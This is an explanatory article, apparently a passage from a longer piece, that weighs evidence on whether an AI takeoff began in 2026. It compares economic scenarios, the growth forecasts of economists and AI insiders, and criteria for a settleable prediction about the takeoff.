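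On the fast-capability path, computing power shows no sign of a takeoff. In Gan's model of the same 18 months, it doubles every six months throughout, so the doubling time never shortens.

Korinek and colleagues don't separate chips from other capital, and they assume a total capital stock of 3.5 times yearly output. Without AI, US output in 2030 would be about $33.5 trillion, so the capital stock would be about $117 trillion. The extreme scenario needs 56% more, or an extra $66 trillion. If world spending on AI equipment is $1 trillion in 2026 and grows by 70% a year, it will total about $10.5 trillion from 2026 through 2029.

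Not all the extra capital would be chips, but Korinek and colleagues say that the capital that does automated cognitive work is disproportionately computing equipment, so chip production would probably have to accelerate sharply. The $66 trillion sum is also a reason to doubt the scenario's dates, because it is about half of what the United States would produce between mid-2026 and 2030. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they let capital grow more easily than historical saving rates would allow. They argue that investors around the world can finance data centres, which take only a year or two to build.

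Whether the criterion "research goes twice as fast" is met depends on whose research it covers. Anthropic may be improving its models twice as fast as before. Financial Express reports that the extreme scenario assumes AI systems can repeatedly improve themselves, yet the economy's stock of ideas grows by only 2.02% a year in that scenario in 2030, 1.2 times the 1.67% rate without AI. One company could therefore meet the criterion in 2026 while the whole economy still falls short of it in 2030.

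### Where the world stands in late 2026

| Criterion | Latest reading | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip growth accelerates | Computing power sold per quarter doubles every nine months, more slowly than in 2023 | No |
| AI research goes twice as fast | Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, and AI alone accounts for about 1.7 times | Borderline |
| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo thinks AI makes engineers about 2 times as fast, and that 20 times is needed | No |
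| TED-AI | Kokotajlo's median forecast is November 2028 | No |
| Output grows 10% in a year | 3.1% for the world and 2.3% for the United States | No |
| Output doubles in four years | Needs about 19% a year | No |
| Output doubles in one year | Needs 100% | No |

Because one criterion is close to its threshold and the others are not, informed people can describe the same autumn in opposite ways.

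On 17 October Anthropic's Jack Clark gave the Per Jacobsson Lecture at the IMF and World Bank annual meetings in Bangkok. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) quotes him as saying of the technological singularity that "this year we've gained convincing evidence that it has now begun". His evidence was AI's rapid improvement at hard problems in mathematics, physics, biology and other sciences. He described a loop in which better AI leads to discoveries that improve technology, which then allows more capable AI.

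None of this is a claim about output, and part of it is a forecast, since Clark said he expected science as a whole to speed up "in the coming years". By "singularity" he seems to have meant that AI has begun to contribute to the research that improves it, which fits the one borderline row of the table. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) instead describes the singularity as AI development outpacing human control. Clark had recently signed a paper by 22 AI experts that, according to Infobae's *Anthropic aboga por compartir mecanismos de seguridad a falta de regulación común* (2026), asks governments for laws to prevent an intelligence explosion, which suggests he didn't think one was well under way.

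Clark also said that US GDP of $44 trillion, the extreme scenario's figure for 2030, would require new industries and inventions. But faster discovery contributes almost nothing to that figure, so the figure is not evidence for his view that science will speed up.

Six days later, Messer published an argument that AI is missing from the GDP figures apart from spending on data centres. He recalls asking a room of technology founders why, if AI was as important as they said, inflation was not falling and GDP growth was not spiking. Inflation is a poor test, because central banks try to keep it near a target and would probably respond if AI made goods much cheaper. Growth is a better test, but he puts companies' spending on generative AI in 2025 at $30–40 billion, or about 0.1% of US GDP. Even if every dollar had produced three dollars of extra output, the effect on growth would have been hard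 to see.

Messer accepts that AI is important and says adoption is going faster than almost anyone expects, so he and Clark mostly agree about AI but disagree about which measure deserves attention. The IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, is also optimistic. According to Infobae, she thinks AI could add up to half a percentage point a year to world growth if governments and companies handle it well. That would be a very large gain by the IMF's standards, but growth of 3.6% instead of 3.1% would not meet any criterion in the table.

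### Why economists and AI insiders forecast different growth

Forecasts for the 2030s are harder to reconcile. Moll and Imas list several from people who work in AI. Dario Amodei has said that AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that it could reach 30% or more within the decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas add that double-digit predictions are common among insiders in economist Tom Cunningham's collection of growth forecasts for 2025–2035.

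Economists' figures are much lower. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites Jones and Tonetti's estimate that output will be 4% higher by 2040. *Who's right about AI* (Thornhill) describes a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas study whose central forecast was that US GDP per person would grow 2.1% a year for ten years. The bank also considered a scenario in which humans go extinct and GDP falls to zero.

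Some of the difference arises because the forecasts use different variables. One is a level in 2040, another is growth per person, and others are possible peak growth rates. The table converts them to yearly growth of total output, assuming 2% growth without AI and 0.3% population growth.

| Forecaster | Forecast as stated | Yearly growth of total output |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | Output 4% higher by 2040 | about 2.3% |
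| Dallas Fed | 2.1% per person for ten years | about 2.4% |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% | 4–5% |
| Amodei | 10–15% | 10–15% |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% or more | 30% or more |
| Douglas | Doublings in the 2030s | 15% if output doubles twice in the decade, 100% if it doubles every year |

Converting the forecasts to the same units changes most of them by a few tenths of a percentage point, which barely affects a gap of ten points or more. Douglas's forecast is the exception, because his wording could mean anything from 15% to 100%. Moll and Imas take him to mean 100%, but he may have meant a much lower figure.

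Mixing up average and peak growth causes more serious confusion. If growth were 2.5% for eight years and then 10% for two, it would average 4% over the decade. An economist who forecasts an average of 4% and an insider who forecasts a year of 10% could both be right. Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future* reports that Tamay Besiroglu, who runs the AI company Mechanize, opened a Stanford seminar in October 2025 by contrasting AI researchers' views with a survey of leading growth economists. The economists were forecasting sustained growth of the whole world economy, which is much harder to raise than one country's growth in its best year.

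But Moll and Imas think even one year above 10% is extremely unlikely by the mid-2030s, so the two camps can't be reconciled this way and do hold different beliefs. Coey attributes most of the divergence to weak links. Economists treat these bottleneck tasks as a serious constraint, while people who build AI tend to expect it to learn them too.

A survey from March 2026 supports the view that beliefs about the economy matter more than beliefs about AI. It covered academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but yearly GDP growth of only 2.5%. When asked to assume that AI would progress rapidly and surpass people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts still expected growth of about 4%. So the insiders who predict double-digit growth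 are not typical of AI companies' staff, and many forecasters who accept fast AI progress do not predict fast growth.

The formula of Korinek and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much each belief contributes. Their productivity gain for 2030 is about 0.7% in the modest scenario and 14% in the extreme one, a 20-fold difference. It is the product of three ratios:

20 = 2.5 (share of tasks AI affects) × 3 (how much people use it on them) × 2.7 (gain from each use)

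On a log scale, how much people use AI accounts for a little over a third of the difference. The number of tasks it can help with and how much it helps account for a little under a third each. Two people who agreed exactly on the last two could still give estimates of use that differ threefold.

People also disagree when they are all asked about the same variable. When Korinek and colleagues ran each American respondent's answers through their model, the middle half of the growth rates for 2030 ranged from 3% to 10%. About 30% of respondents expected AI to save no time on a task suited to it, while 49% expected it to at least halve the time.

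Clark and Messer therefore disagree about the present almost entirely because they use different variables, but this explains only a small part of the gap between forecasts for the 2030s. Moll and Imas suggest that insiders extrapolate from their own surroundings to the whole economy, have a motive to believe in fast growth, or are too attracted to the mathematics of growth theory. Economists could be making the opposite mistake by extrapolating from two centuries in which no technology could do most people's jobs. It seems better to write down what each side expects to observe than to argue about motives.

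### Writing a criterion that someone can settle

A prediction about takeoff is useful only if people who disagree about it now will agree later on whether it came true. Writing one takes eight decisions:

1. Choose the quantity. "Growth" could mean total output or output per person, and "research speed" could mean one company's or the whole economy's.
2. Name the region. The extreme scenario has 10% growth in the United States before 2030 and nothing like it in the world as a whole.
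3. Fix the start and end dates, and say how to measure a year. Calendar-year averages and twelve-month changes can put the same acceleration more than a year apart.
4. Set the threshold, then check it against history and against the future you have in mind. A one-year doubling is useless as a threshold for training compute, and a four-year doubling of output is useless to someone who expects 15% growth.
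5. Name the data source and the edition, since later editions revise past growth.
6. Say what happens after revisions and slumps. The simplest rules are that later editions do not reopen the question, and that growth after a recession counts only once output has passed its previous peak.
7. Agree on who decides. The judge should have access to the data and nothing to gain from the answer, which rules out an AI company judging its own research speed. There should also be a rule for what to do if the source stops publishing.
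8. Write down in advance what it would mean if another metric disagreed. Otherwise, whoever loses can switch to a different metric afterwards.

The claim that the takeoff has already started shows how much these decisions change. Oman Observer's *The singularity and our institutions* (2026) discusses a version from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote that the take-off has begun and that digital superintelligence is within reach. As it stands, nobody could prove him wrong, because he names no quantity or date. A version that someone could settle might read:

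> Between 31 December 2026 and 31 December 2028, the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index will rise by at least 45 points, including at least 20 points in each year.

The index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so continuing the trend would add 30 points over two years and fail. A one-time jump of 15 points on top of the trend would bring the gain to 45 points but fail the yearly condition. A lasting doubling of that pace would add 60 points and pass.

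A model from any country counts if its developer has released it to customers by the end date. Both sides choose a judge beforehand, who takes the scores from Epoch AI's public table as it stands on 31 January 2029. If Epoch AI changes the scale, the judge converts old scores using models that appear on both versions. The highest score cannot fall, but a pause in training could keep it from rising. If a law or treaty stops the leading developers from training new models for more than three months, the deadline moves later by the length of the pause. A voluntary delay of a few weeks, like the one Anthropic announced in November, does not change the deadline. The bet is void if Epoch AI stops publishing the index.

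If the index passes this test while US growth stays below 5%, the claim is still true, because it is about AI systems rather than their effects. Capabilities would have taken off, but their impact might come later or not at all. If the index fails but output grows by 10%, the first things to check are a construction boom, a rebound from a recession, and firms making better use of AI they already had. If an AI company reports that its research has doubled in speed while the index stays on trend, the company may be catching up with its rivals or holding back its best models.

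This is a narrower claim than Altman's, and he might not accept it as a fair translation. The 17-point gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra took 13 months, a rate below 20 points a year, so by this test the takeoff had not begun.
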